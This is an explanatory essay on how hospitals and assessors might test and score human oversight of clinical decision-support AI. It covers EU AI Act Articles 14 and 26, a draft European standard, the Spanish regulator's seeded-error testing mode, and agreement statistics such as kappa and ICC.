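# Testing and Scoring Human Oversight of AI in Clinical Decision Support

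## What human command means and how a requirement becomes a score

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Some of it is decades old and simple, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Newer systems use machine learning to estimate a patient's risk and propose treatment. Laws, standards and professional bodies call for clinicians to stay in control of these systems, and a hospital that has to show it complies needs a way to check whether its clinicians are actually in control or only appear to be.

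A sepsis alert is an everyday example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and it needs fast treatment. The software calculates a risk score from the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results in the patient's record, and shows a warning when the score passes a set level. It may also propose a bundle of orders for blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics. A doctor can accept the proposal or override it by rejecting or changing it. The software can raise a false alarm that leads to needless antibiotics, or give no warning when a patient is getting worse. A model with good published figures may still perform poorly on a given ward. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely deployed commercial sepsis model that did substantially worse in outside evaluation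 than its development figures had suggested.

The company that puts such a system on the market is its provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. Human oversight covers the arrangements, tools and acts by which assigned people monitor the system and correct or stop it. These people are called overseers, and in clinical decision support the overseer is usually the clinician who receives the advice. Overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have measured this bias in clinicians by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

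### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, written by an expert group that the European Commission set up, name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to secure proper oversight. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the group published a first draft in December 2018, took comments, and delivered a revised text in March 2019.

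Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) restate the three modes in *AI and Human Oversight*, with examples from clinical research. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in decisions as they are made. For example, software screens candidates for a drug trial and a researcher reviews its selections. With a human on the loop, the software runs by itself while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Their example is a program that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on the ones it cannot handle. With a human in command, people hold ultimate authority over the system, whatever it does by itself. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a prediction of safety risks in a trial, which is hard to tell apart from their example of a human in the loop. They also match the modes to levels of risk, with on-the-loop for low risk and in-the-loop for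 medium and high, but this pairing is their own proposal.

Suppose a sepsis alert cannot place any order until a doctor clicks "accept". The doctor is in the loop for every decision. Now suppose she is covering several wards at night, and the screen shows a score without the values behind it. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting means typing a justification and phoning a senior colleague. She will accept nearly every time, and her click will add almost nothing to patient safety. Velicki and colleagues argue that clinicians who lack the time, information or authority to challenge a system do not exercise meaningful oversight. The click can even do harm, because it attaches the doctor's name to the decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić report the concern that clinicians become scapegoats for failures that began in opaque software.

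The loop terms describe where a person sits in the workflow, but not what that person can do there. Human command, as a requirement, means that people keep final authority over an AI system and can in practice question it, overrule it, stop it and work without it. Working without the system depends on clinicians' own skills, such as whether a doctor could still recognise sepsis without the alert, so no on-screen control can provide this ability. Velicki and colleagues propose that hospitals periodically assess how clinicians perform without the software, and rehearse both wrong outputs and outages in simulation.

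### From requirement to score

Nobody can inspect "command" directly. An assessor has to break it down, and the usual chain has six links.

The requirement is that clinicians stay in command of the sepsis alert. A sub-requirement is one part of it, narrow enough for someone to judge it met or not met on stated evidence, for example that doctors notice when the alert is wrong. The indicator is the observable quantity or document used to make that judgment, such as the share of wrong alerts that doctors reject. The evidence is what the assessor collects, perhaps results from a simulation with 50 patient cases, ten of which contain a seeded error (a wrong output planted to test whether anyone catches it). The threshold is the value that counts as good enough, say eight out of ten. If the doctors reject only seven, the score is "not met", and another rule has to combine it with the scores for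 the other sub-requirements.

Every number in that example is invented, and another assessor could justify different ones. The rule for combining the scores matters as much as the threshold. If the rule averages them, excellent paperwork can make up for doctors failing to notice when an alert is wrong.

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) build the first half of this chain for the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, meaning those used where failures may harm health, safety or fundamental rights. They group these obligations under eleven requirements, seven of them taken from the 2019 guidelines, split each into sub-requirements, and attach verification methods to each. They sort the methods into controls, which examine processes, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour under specified conditions. They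 acknowledge that others could split the law differently.

Their treatment of human oversight has three sub-requirements and seven methods. The methods include confirming that an operator can take over at any time, assessing whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene, and checking for tamper-evident logs. Three more concern users' consent, preferences and freedom to opt out, which have little to do with whether a doctor catches a bad alert. None of the seven has a pass mark. All seven are controls, whereas five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests. A test could probably show whether operators are "able to supervise", so the absence of tests seems to reflect the state of the field more than the nature of the subject.

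### Existing, being used, working

The same gap appears in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), which describes compliance tests ranging from checklists to experiments. Its example checklist items follow Article 14, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, more or less word for word: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. In an experiment, researchers would watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should, and override correctly.

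For scoring, it helps to distinguish evidence that an oversight arrangement exists, evidence that people use it, and evidence that it works.

Evidence that oversight exists, such as a policy, a training certificate or a reject button, is easy to produce. Evidence that it is used comes mostly from logs, which record how often doctors override an alert or open the explanation behind it. These logs cannot prove that oversight works. Suppose doctors rejected 30 of 1,000 alerts. If exactly those 30 were wrong, the oversight was perfect, but if 200 were wrong, doctors let at least 170 bad recommendations through. The log would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which alerts were wrong.

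Evidence of the third kind is hard to obtain because it requires that knowledge. Langer and colleagues list other difficulties, including the need for staff trained in experimental methods, results that may not carry over from one setting to another, and uncertainty about whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of personnel. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. However, a checklist may leave no doubt when it should, since a ward with a policy, a certificate and a button passes even if nobody has ever rejected an alert. Still, Langer and colleagues are right that without testable standards, almost any arrangement can count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its version was the best possible one.

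### Two accounts of what oversight consists of

One widely used set of sub-requirements comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

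- Causal power: the overseer can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. A doctor who can cancel the antibiotics has it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to make a difference. A reject button would be one if the pharmacy had already sent the drugs up.
- Epistemic access: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
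- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep undermines this, and so does work so dull that attention drifts.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly. A doctor who accepts every alert to get through the list faster fails here even if the other conditions hold.

The first three are the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They then list sixteen factors that help or hinder it, from training to time pressure. Some can do either. Accountability can make an overseer more careful, but an overseer who has to file a report after each override, and none after an acceptance, may let a bad output stand. Another factor is role conflict. Sterz and colleagues worry about people who use a system's advice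 for their own decisions and are also supposed to oversee the system, which is the normal position of a doctor with a sepsis alert.

The "if and only if" rests on a conceptual argument, without experimental evidence. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some indirect support from an experiment outside medicine, in which a drone crashed while participants were overseeing it. Participants who had been given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. This suggests that the conditions are connected in practice, so an employer who removes real options may also weaken the overseer's sense of understanding the situation. However, the study concerns feelings of responsibility, and its result does not show how well people catch errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the same four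 conditions to the design of the overseer's job, and claims only that designers cannot prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely through satisfying work.

The main difficulty in setting a threshold is that the definitions rest on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues are deliberately vague here. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how effective an overseer needs to be in a given setting.

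*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that brings the four conditions closer to something an assessor could check. The framework came from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, and the team includes two of the people behind the four conditions. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring has three preconditions: overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant cues, and interpret those cues correctly. Intervention has two: the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action is available and viable at that moment. For a sepsis alert, an assessor could check, for example, whether the screen shows the blood result that raised the score and whether the doctor on duty has permission to cancel the order.

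The framework also adds that oversight happens in layers. In its example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects a faulty report for one patient in real time. A clinical safety officer tracks the software's performance across many patients and may find that it is getting worse. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. The layers matter for scoring because a slow decline in accuracy can be invisible in any single case, so an assessor who tests only the doctors will miss it.

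Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is a tougher standard than catching errors, because overseers can also cause harm by overriding good advice. The team offers a documentation template, which they tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in exposed problems, such as the risk in the hiring case that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. But a completed template shows only that someone has designed an oversight arrangement, and the team warns that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

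### Five requirements from medical ethics

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, come at the problem from bioethics. They argue that the AI Act asks whether a system is safe to operate, while a doctor also has to ask whether its use is appropriate for this patient, a question that only the meeting between the two can answer. Under the name "meaningful human control" they set out five requirements:

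- Clinical judgement comes first. A risk score or recommended pathway enters the decision as evidence, and the clinician may choose otherwise.
- No forced automation. Departing from the recommendation has to be as easy as accepting it, and a system's preferred option should carry no penalty for those who justifiably leave it.
- Traceability and explainability. The clinician knows which variables the system estimates, what it assumes, and whether its output describes this patient or a population.
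- Transparency towards patients, who should know that AI helped to produce a recommendation and what the alternatives are.
- Clinicians retain authority over which of the available tools they use in a given case. The hospital still decides what to buy.

One objection to putting judgement first is that it protects doctors' mistakes as well as their insight, even when the alert is more accurate than the doctor. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept part of this. They say that where evidence shows a tool reduces error, a clinician who ignores it without justification fails professionally. But they think accuracy creates only a duty to consult the tool, not a duty to defer to it. That seems right, though the assessor must still distinguish a justified departure from a stubborn one.

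The five requirements are a normative proposal, and their proponents say that empirical studies still have to test and refine them. Some are much easier to turn into indicators than others. Forced automation is the most promising, because an assessor can compare the clicks and seconds it takes to accept an alert with those it takes to reject one. An assessor can also ask patients what their doctors told them. It is much less clear what would count as evidence that a doctor weighed a recommendation against a patient's values.

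The two approaches can also lead to different judgments of the same event. Suppose a dying patient who has chosen comfort care develops sepsis, and the sepsis alert correctly fires. The doctor rejects the proposed antibiotics because the patient does not want them. This is human command at its best on the ethicists' account, but the doctor would lose points under a scoring scheme that counts every rejected correct alert as an error.

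### Validity, reliability and the trouble with 84% agreement

That disagreement is about validity, or how well a score measures what it claims to measure, which here is whether people can control the system. Software can now grade surgeons' skill from video, but Velicki and colleagues caution that high accuracy in a laboratory does not make such a grade fit for certifying surgeons. Someone first has to show that the grade reflects competence that matters to patients, holds up across institutions, and is not just an effect of the camera angle. A score for human command needs the same kind of evidence. If it rises when a hospital writes longer policies but not when its doctors get better at catching wrong alerts, it measures policy writing rather than human control.

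Reliability, which is separate from validity, is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same score. For human command, the most pressing kind is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent assessors give the same score to the same thing. A reliable score may still be invalid, since two assessors can agree perfectly on the length of a policy without measuring human command. Low reliability does limit validity, because a score that depends on who did the assessment is poor evidence about the hospital.

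The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but it can be very misleading. Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 decision-support deployments as pass or fail.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 deployments, which sounds respectable. But each of them passes 90% of everything. If both had handed out their passes at random in that proportion, they would have agreed on a pass in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and on a fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 82% in total. Kappa is a statistic that takes this into account. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

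kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa near 0 means little or no agreement beyond chance. The table also shows low agreement, since assessor B failed only two of the ten deployments that assessor A failed. A hospital that fails under one assessor would therefore most likely have passed under the other. This matters because the purpose of commissioning an assessment is to find failures.

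Kappa depends partly on how the disagreements are split between the assessors. If A had passed and B had failed all 16 disputed deployments, kappa would be 0.17. It depends far more on how common passes are. With 42 joint passes, 42 joint fails and the same 16 disagreements split evenly, raw agreement is still 84%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.68. A low kappa can therefore mean that the assessors were careless, or that the deployments were so alike that chance agreement was already high. A reader needs the full table to judge which.

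Pass and fail are categories. When assessors give numerical ratings, say from 0 to 100, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its basic form it is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between deployments / (variance between deployments + variance from assessors and error)

If the variance between deployments is 100 and the variance from assessors and error is 25, the ICC is 0.8. In a group of very similar hospitals, where the variance between deployments is only 5 and the other variance is still 25, the ICC falls to 0.17, although the assessors are no worse than before. Some versions of the ICC measure only consistency between assessors, while others measure absolute agreement. If one assessor always rates ten points higher than the other, the ICC for consistency will be perfect, but the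 ICC for absolute agreement will be below 1. Absolute agreement is the better measure where a hospital needs 70 points to pass, since ten points can decide the result.

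## The EU AI Act and the draft European standard on human oversight

Agreement statistics are useful only when assessors have something specific to judge. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and its fourth paragraph gives assessors a list of five things that overseers must be able to do. The wording of *Article 14 Human Oversight* has not changed since the Act was adopted in 2024, although a 2026 amendment postponed the date from which medical devices must comply.

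Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the five things listed in Article 14(4). The hospital's duties as deployer are in Article 26.

The first paragraph of Article 14 refers to effective oversight, and the second gives its aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An assessor who takes those paragraphs seriously will want to know whether doctors catch wrong alerts, as well as whether the system enables them to. A provider could argue that enabling them is enough, and that if the screen shows the blood results and the reject button works, the provider is not at fault when a doctor follows a wrong sepsis alert. The Act leaves open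 how much evidence anyone has to produce that doctors catch wrong alerts.

### Five capabilities and the evidence for them

Point (a) requires overseers to be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its compliance guide for hospitals with an imaginary cancer centre that buys software to suggest treatment for advanced breast cancer. Before launch, the centre runs 100 of its own past cases through the software and looks separately at patients over 80. Afterwards, it tracks how often the doctors' final decision matches the software's suggestion.

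A hospital with a sepsis alert could keep similar records. The match rate is hard to interpret, though, because it rises both when the software improves and when doctors stop questioning it. The records also don't show whether the doctor on duty knows the alert's weak points, which a ten-minute quiz would show.

Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output, known as automation bias. Most hospitals would probably show an assessor a training slide and a list of signatures. These would show that doctors had been told about automation bias, but not that they think of it during a night shift, and a doctor who does think of it may still follow a wrong alert. Results from a test with seeded errors would be much better evidence of how doctors behave, but they go beyond what point (b) literally requires.

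Point (c), correct interpretation of the output, is probably the easiest to test, because there is usually a right answer. A sepsis score of 30, for example, might mean a 30% chance of sepsis, or just 30 points on a scale that doesn't measure probability. An assessor can show doctors ten screens and ask what each output means. (American device law uses a related criterion, whether clinicians can check the basis of the advice for themselves.) The imaginary cancer centre's software displays a confidence score and flags patients who differ from those in its training data. The centre's doctors practise reading these displays on test cases, including some where the software is known to fail.

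Point (d) covers the freedom not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A hospital can show its user permissions, demonstrate each action on a test copy of the software, and produce its logs. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends in its guide to Article 14 that the system record the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. Such a log cannot show whether the overrides were right. A decision not to use the system may leave no trace unless the hospital gives doctors a way to record it.

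Point (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". In the cancer centre, a designated clinical lead can switch off the recommendations immediately and leave the patient data on the screen. The safe state for a sepsis alert is less obvious. If nurses have stopped their manual checks because the software does them, switching it off leaves patients unmonitored for sepsis. AESIA mentions a business continuity plan alongside immediate deactivation, so that the work the system supports can recover. The best evidence for point (e) would be the record of a drill, including who stopped the alert, how long it took, and how the ward checked for sepsis while the alert was off.

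### What the hospital owes under Article 26(2)

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Training is the easiest of these to document. Dennstädt and colleagues note that the Act requires no formal certificate, but they expect hospitals to demonstrate competence through training records and assessments. The records should match the current software version, since an update can change what the alert does well. An assessor can check authority by comparing the written rules with the software's permissions. A junior doctor lacks authority if the rules allow them to override an alert but the software requires a consultant's login to cancel the orders.

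Support is the vaguest of the four and could cover time, staffing, a colleague to call, or protection from blame after a justified override. Hospitals should be able to produce some of the relevant figures, such as how many alerts a doctor receives on a night shift and how many patients she is looking after, but the Act sets no limit for either. The doctor in the earlier example, who covers several wards at night, might have the competence, training and authority to oversee the system and still be unable to do so.

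*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a short guide from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists further Article 26 duties related to oversight: following the instructions for use, ensuring that input data are relevant and representative, and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise. Breaches of the high-risk obligations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

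### When the duties apply to medical AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July and gives hospitals more time than they expected. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the 2028 date applies to devices that need assessment by a notified body (an independent organisation that checks products before sale) and gives their manufacturers twelve more months.

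IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) points out that some medical software may come under the earlier date. Emergency triage is the most likely case, because Annex III names it. Guidance from before July 2026 is unreliable on these points. For example, Dennstädt and colleagues were still telling hospitals in June 2026 to prepare for August 2026.

The new dates are fixed and, according to Legal 500, do not depend on when standards are published, although late standards were one reason for the delay. For many hospitals, a transitional rule may matter more than either date. A high-risk system already on the market before its starting date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alert in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities face a stricter rule, which could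 cover some public hospitals.

The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, despite a serious attempt to change this. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Medical Device Regulation is in Section A, so manufacturers of AI devices have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the device rules. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and its requirements come in through the products' own legislation. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported, and Parliament's amendments of March 2026 included the same change. The compromise in May left medical devices under the high-risk rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complained in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that industrial AI had secured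 an exemption and medical devices had not.

The route could still change in two ways. First, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus itself, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. According to Mondaq, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the specifics. Second, the EU could revise the device rules themselves. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, expected the question to be addressed mainly in that revision, since the Commission's proposal would make device law the primary framework.

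Human oversight should be one of the harder requirements to set aside on grounds of equivalence. The Medical Device Regulation covers usability and errors in use, but it has no oversight duty equivalent to Article 14, so the Commission would struggle to show that patients keep the same protection.

The Omnibus softened a related duty in Article 4 of the AI Act. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and they now have to take measures that support its development. Article 26(2) separately covers the competence and training of a hospital's overseers, so the change does not relax those requirements.

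### How the draft standard divides the article

Neither article contains a test method or a threshold for how well oversight has to work. In the EU, such details normally come from harmonised standards, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirements. The provider must still comply with the law, but it no longer has to defend its own method in detail. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the law, and the presumption is weaker if this mapping is vague.

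The draft standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 August 2026 as its publication date in Germany and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. VDE and AESIA still place oversight in prEN 18229-1 because it used to share that draft with logging and transparency. The title page of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1 covered only logging by May 2026.

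A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. To speed up their late AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) made an exception allowing drafts with a positive enquiry result to skip the vote. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If Part 3 skips the vote, a serious flaw that a hospital association found in September 2026 might remain in the first official edition.

DIN sells the draft and publishes its contents list. The draft starts from risk management, with headings on identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, the selection of measures, situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload and conflict, and the review of oversight assignments. For a sepsis alert, a risk scenario might be a patient whose weakened immune system produces no fever, so the score stays low. The reaction timeframe could be the time in which a doctor can still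 prevent harm, perhaps minutes for a dangerous drug order and a few hours for a missed infection. Article 14 mentions neither speed nor workload. Both are fairly easy to measure, so these headings may be more useful to an assessor than the law's own list.

The three categories of oversight measure are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In a hospital, these might be a monthly audit of sepsis cases, a warning to the doctor that the software has received implausible data, and a nurse who watches a live display of scores. The audit could reveal that the software has become less accurate, but too late for the patients already affected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene.

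The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it. The second is important because the word "testing" does not appear in Article 14(4)(b). However, the page numbers suggest that both subclauses are short. They start on page 21, as does the next clause, so there is room for a few paragraphs but hardly for a test protocol. The clause on remote biometric identification is about two pages long.

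Another group of headings lists separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. Article 14 covers the first three together in half a sentence. In ordinary language, a doctor disregards a sepsis alert when she closes it and carries on, overrides it when she orders something else instead, and reverses it when she cancels orders that have already gone out. She cannot reverse a dose that the patient has received. Software can easily pass on one of these functions and fail on another.

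None of the draft standard's headings mentions pass marks or scores, and its only annex covers its relationship to the AI Act. Individual clauses may still contain numbers. But BSI's British listing, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI on the market or put it into service, and "not specific to any particular sector". A standard this general is unlikely to state how many wrong sepsis alerts a doctor may let through.

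### The Spanish guide

AESIA's guide, dated 10 December 2025, is more concrete, but it is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it in line with the Omnibus and the standards. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox pilot, a scheme in which companies work through the Act's requirements with authorities. The guide lists measures for each paragraph of Article 14 and illustrates them with two invented cases, one of them a smart insulin pump. The table shows these measures beside the headings of the draft standard, which are matched to the law by their wording.

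| Article 14(4) | Headings in the draft standard | Measures in AESIA's guide |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Continuous monitoring measures; training material | Transparency measures from a companion guide |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Forced error mode; training |
| (c) Interpret the output | Output interpretation support; training material | Detail from general to particular; adapted language; counterfactuals |
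| (d) Decline, disregard, override, reverse | Disregard; override; reverse | Choice between human in the loop and human on the loop |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Safe state transition | The same choice, with immediate deactivation |

Counterfactuals are explanations of what would have changed the result, for example that the sepsis alert would not have fired if the patient's blood pressure had been slightly higher.

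The most useful measure for an assessor is the forced error mode, AESIA's name for seeded errors built into the product. The provider supplies a function that deliberately generates some wrong outputs. It works only in a test environment, with data like those in real use, because a planted error on a live ward could lead to a real treatment error. The deployer switches it on before launch and again in training, and analyses how people respond. In the insulin example, the system proposes an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one.

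This is a small experiment on point (b) in the hospital's own setting, and the provider has to build the tool for it only once. AESIA's guide does not specify how many errors to plant, how obvious they should be, or how many a doctor has to catch. Doctors may also be more alert in a test environment than on a ward, so the result probably overestimates how many errors they would catch in practice.

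The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can help demonstrate compliance. Sixteen concern requirements under other articles of the Act, such as data governance and cybersecurity, and eight are manuals for the monitoring interface. The only document on forced errors is the manual that describes the function. The list does not include the results, so a hospital could have all 32 documents without knowing whether its doctors catch forced errors. The guide has no scoring scheme and refers readers to a separate self-assessment questionnaire that covers the Act's requirements as a whole.

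AESIA also uses the loop terms differently from the earlier definitions. It uses "human on the loop" to mean that a person reviews fully automated actions afterwards and can reverse them. It does not particularly recommend this for high-risk uses, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. It usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, even when there are many. This advice has a weakness on a busy ward, because the more alerts a doctor has to validate, the less attention each one gets.

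### Cheap checklists and costly experiments

Langer and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to assess oversight with checklists, which take few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, or with experiments, which take many resources and are tied to one context. AESIA's documents fit the checklist approach, and its forced error mode fits the experimental one.

Besides the worry about empty paperwork, they object that a checklist can be extended without end. An item taken directly from Article 14, such as "adequate training", calls for a more specific item about what the training contains, and further items could cover the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often the checklist should be repeated, and whether evidence of a problem should trigger a new assessment.

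Some of the difficulties with experiments concern what they can establish. It usually takes several studies to reach a reliable conclusion about, for instance, which kind of explanation helps overseers most. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest that requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to test against. Their main example is fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at the same time. The skills overseers need also differ between settings, from staying vigilant for hours to making an ethical judgement about a single file.

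Some of these problems are smaller in clinical decision support than in hiring or credit scoring. A panel of specialists can usually agree that a proposed antibiotic is wrong for a patient with a known allergy, so planted errors of that kind have a right answer. Cost remains a problem, though, because precise results require large tests. If one doctor catches eight of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If 20 doctors face ten errors each and catch 160 of the 200, the interval for the group narrows to about 74% to 85%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats all 200 answers as independent, while some doctors are consistently better than others. A hospital can therefore test a group of doctors with reasonable effort, but certifying each of them would take a much longer test.

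Langer and colleagues want to combine the two, and the forced error mode is a promising way to do so, as long as assessors ask for its results. Some questions in the checklist, such as who has the authority to stop the system, would not be answered this way, but a document or a demonstration is enough for those.

### Could an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green's 2021 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. Such a rule makes a doubtful system acceptable on the grounds that a person will correct its mistakes. If people cannot reliably do so, the mistakes continue, but the system now has official approval and a person can be blamed for them. This objection is more basic than the dispute over testing, which assumes that an oversight requirement is worth having if it can be verified.

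The compliance guide by Dennstädt and colleagues shows how what Green describes in governments could also happen in a hospital. Their imaginary cancer centre discovers that the software was trained mainly on data from North American and European patients, and that it may do worse for patients of Asian or African descent, who are common at the centre. The centre uses the software anyway, covers the problem in staff training, tells doctors to apply extra scrutiny to those patients, and logs their overrides. Nobody checks whether doctors can tell which recommendations are wrong. Dennstädt and colleagues also suggest that a hospital can streamline its assessment of a diagnostic tool's effects on fundamental rights when the tool has a high degree of human oversight. If that oversight exists mostly on paper, the hospital has no good reason to examine the software less closely.

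The AI Act partly answers Green's objection. Oversight is one requirement among several, alongside risk management, data quality and accuracy, and Article 14(2) gives it a particular role where risks persist despite the other requirements. A provider therefore cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate sepsis alert and rely on doctors to make up for it. The draft standard also has a heading on "limitations on residual risk" for measures that the deployer carries out, which suggests that it is meant to limit how much risk a provider can hand over. But these safeguards depend on somebody assessing the software alone, without crediting it for errors the doctor catches. Green's objection seems strongest where nobody does this, and weaker where an assessor has tested both the software and the doctors.

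In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether point (b) should demand only awareness of the bias when the law could regulate the risk directly. A provider can promote awareness with a paragraph in the manual, but reducing the bias could mean changing the screen so that a doctor records her own impression before she sees the score, or cutting the number of alerts. The hospital controls some of those changes. A duty of awareness also tends to put the burden on the individual doctor, who is expected to resist the bias once she has been warned about it.

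The law's modest wording is defensible on practical grounds, because nobody can promise that overseers will be free of automation bias, and a law that demanded it would be impossible to obey. But providers and hospitals could measure the bias and act when it is high, and the law could require them to do so. The draft standard's heading on testing points in this direction. However, the standard is mainly for providers, so a test under it might use a sample of users chosen by the manufacturer, and the results might be a poor guide to how a tired doctor in a particular hospital would perform.

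### A clinical profile on top of the general standard

Bisconti and Galisai propose a way to turn general requirements into usable numbers. General standards would define methods, processes and the structure of the evidence for all AI systems, and sector profiles would add the metrics, operating conditions and thresholds for a particular use. They separate the two because tolerance for error depends on the field. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis. Shared methods would also let laboratories reuse their tools and expertise across sectors.

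Clinical decision support is one of their examples. A clinical profile could require a triage model to keep a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) at stated levels of disease prevalence. It could also require the model's confidence estimates to stay accurate across demographic groups.

These thresholds all apply to the software. A profile for oversight would need equivalents for the people using the software, and the headings of the draft standard are a starting point. For sepsis alerts, a profile could set a reaction time, a maximum number of alerts per doctor per shift, and a minimum share of seeded errors that a group of doctors must catch under a realistic workload. It should also limit how often doctors reject correct alerts, because otherwise a ward could pass by rejecting every alert.

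Nobody yet knows what the pass marks should be. A threshold negotiated by committee members could look scientific without being so, and it would be hard to change once it was in a standard. "Clinical" may also be too broad a category, because a radiologist reading scans and a nurse handling alarms work at very different speeds. A profile could first fix the test method and require hospitals to report their results, then add pass marks once there are enough results to compare. This would delay the pass marks by some years, but it would make the first results comparable.

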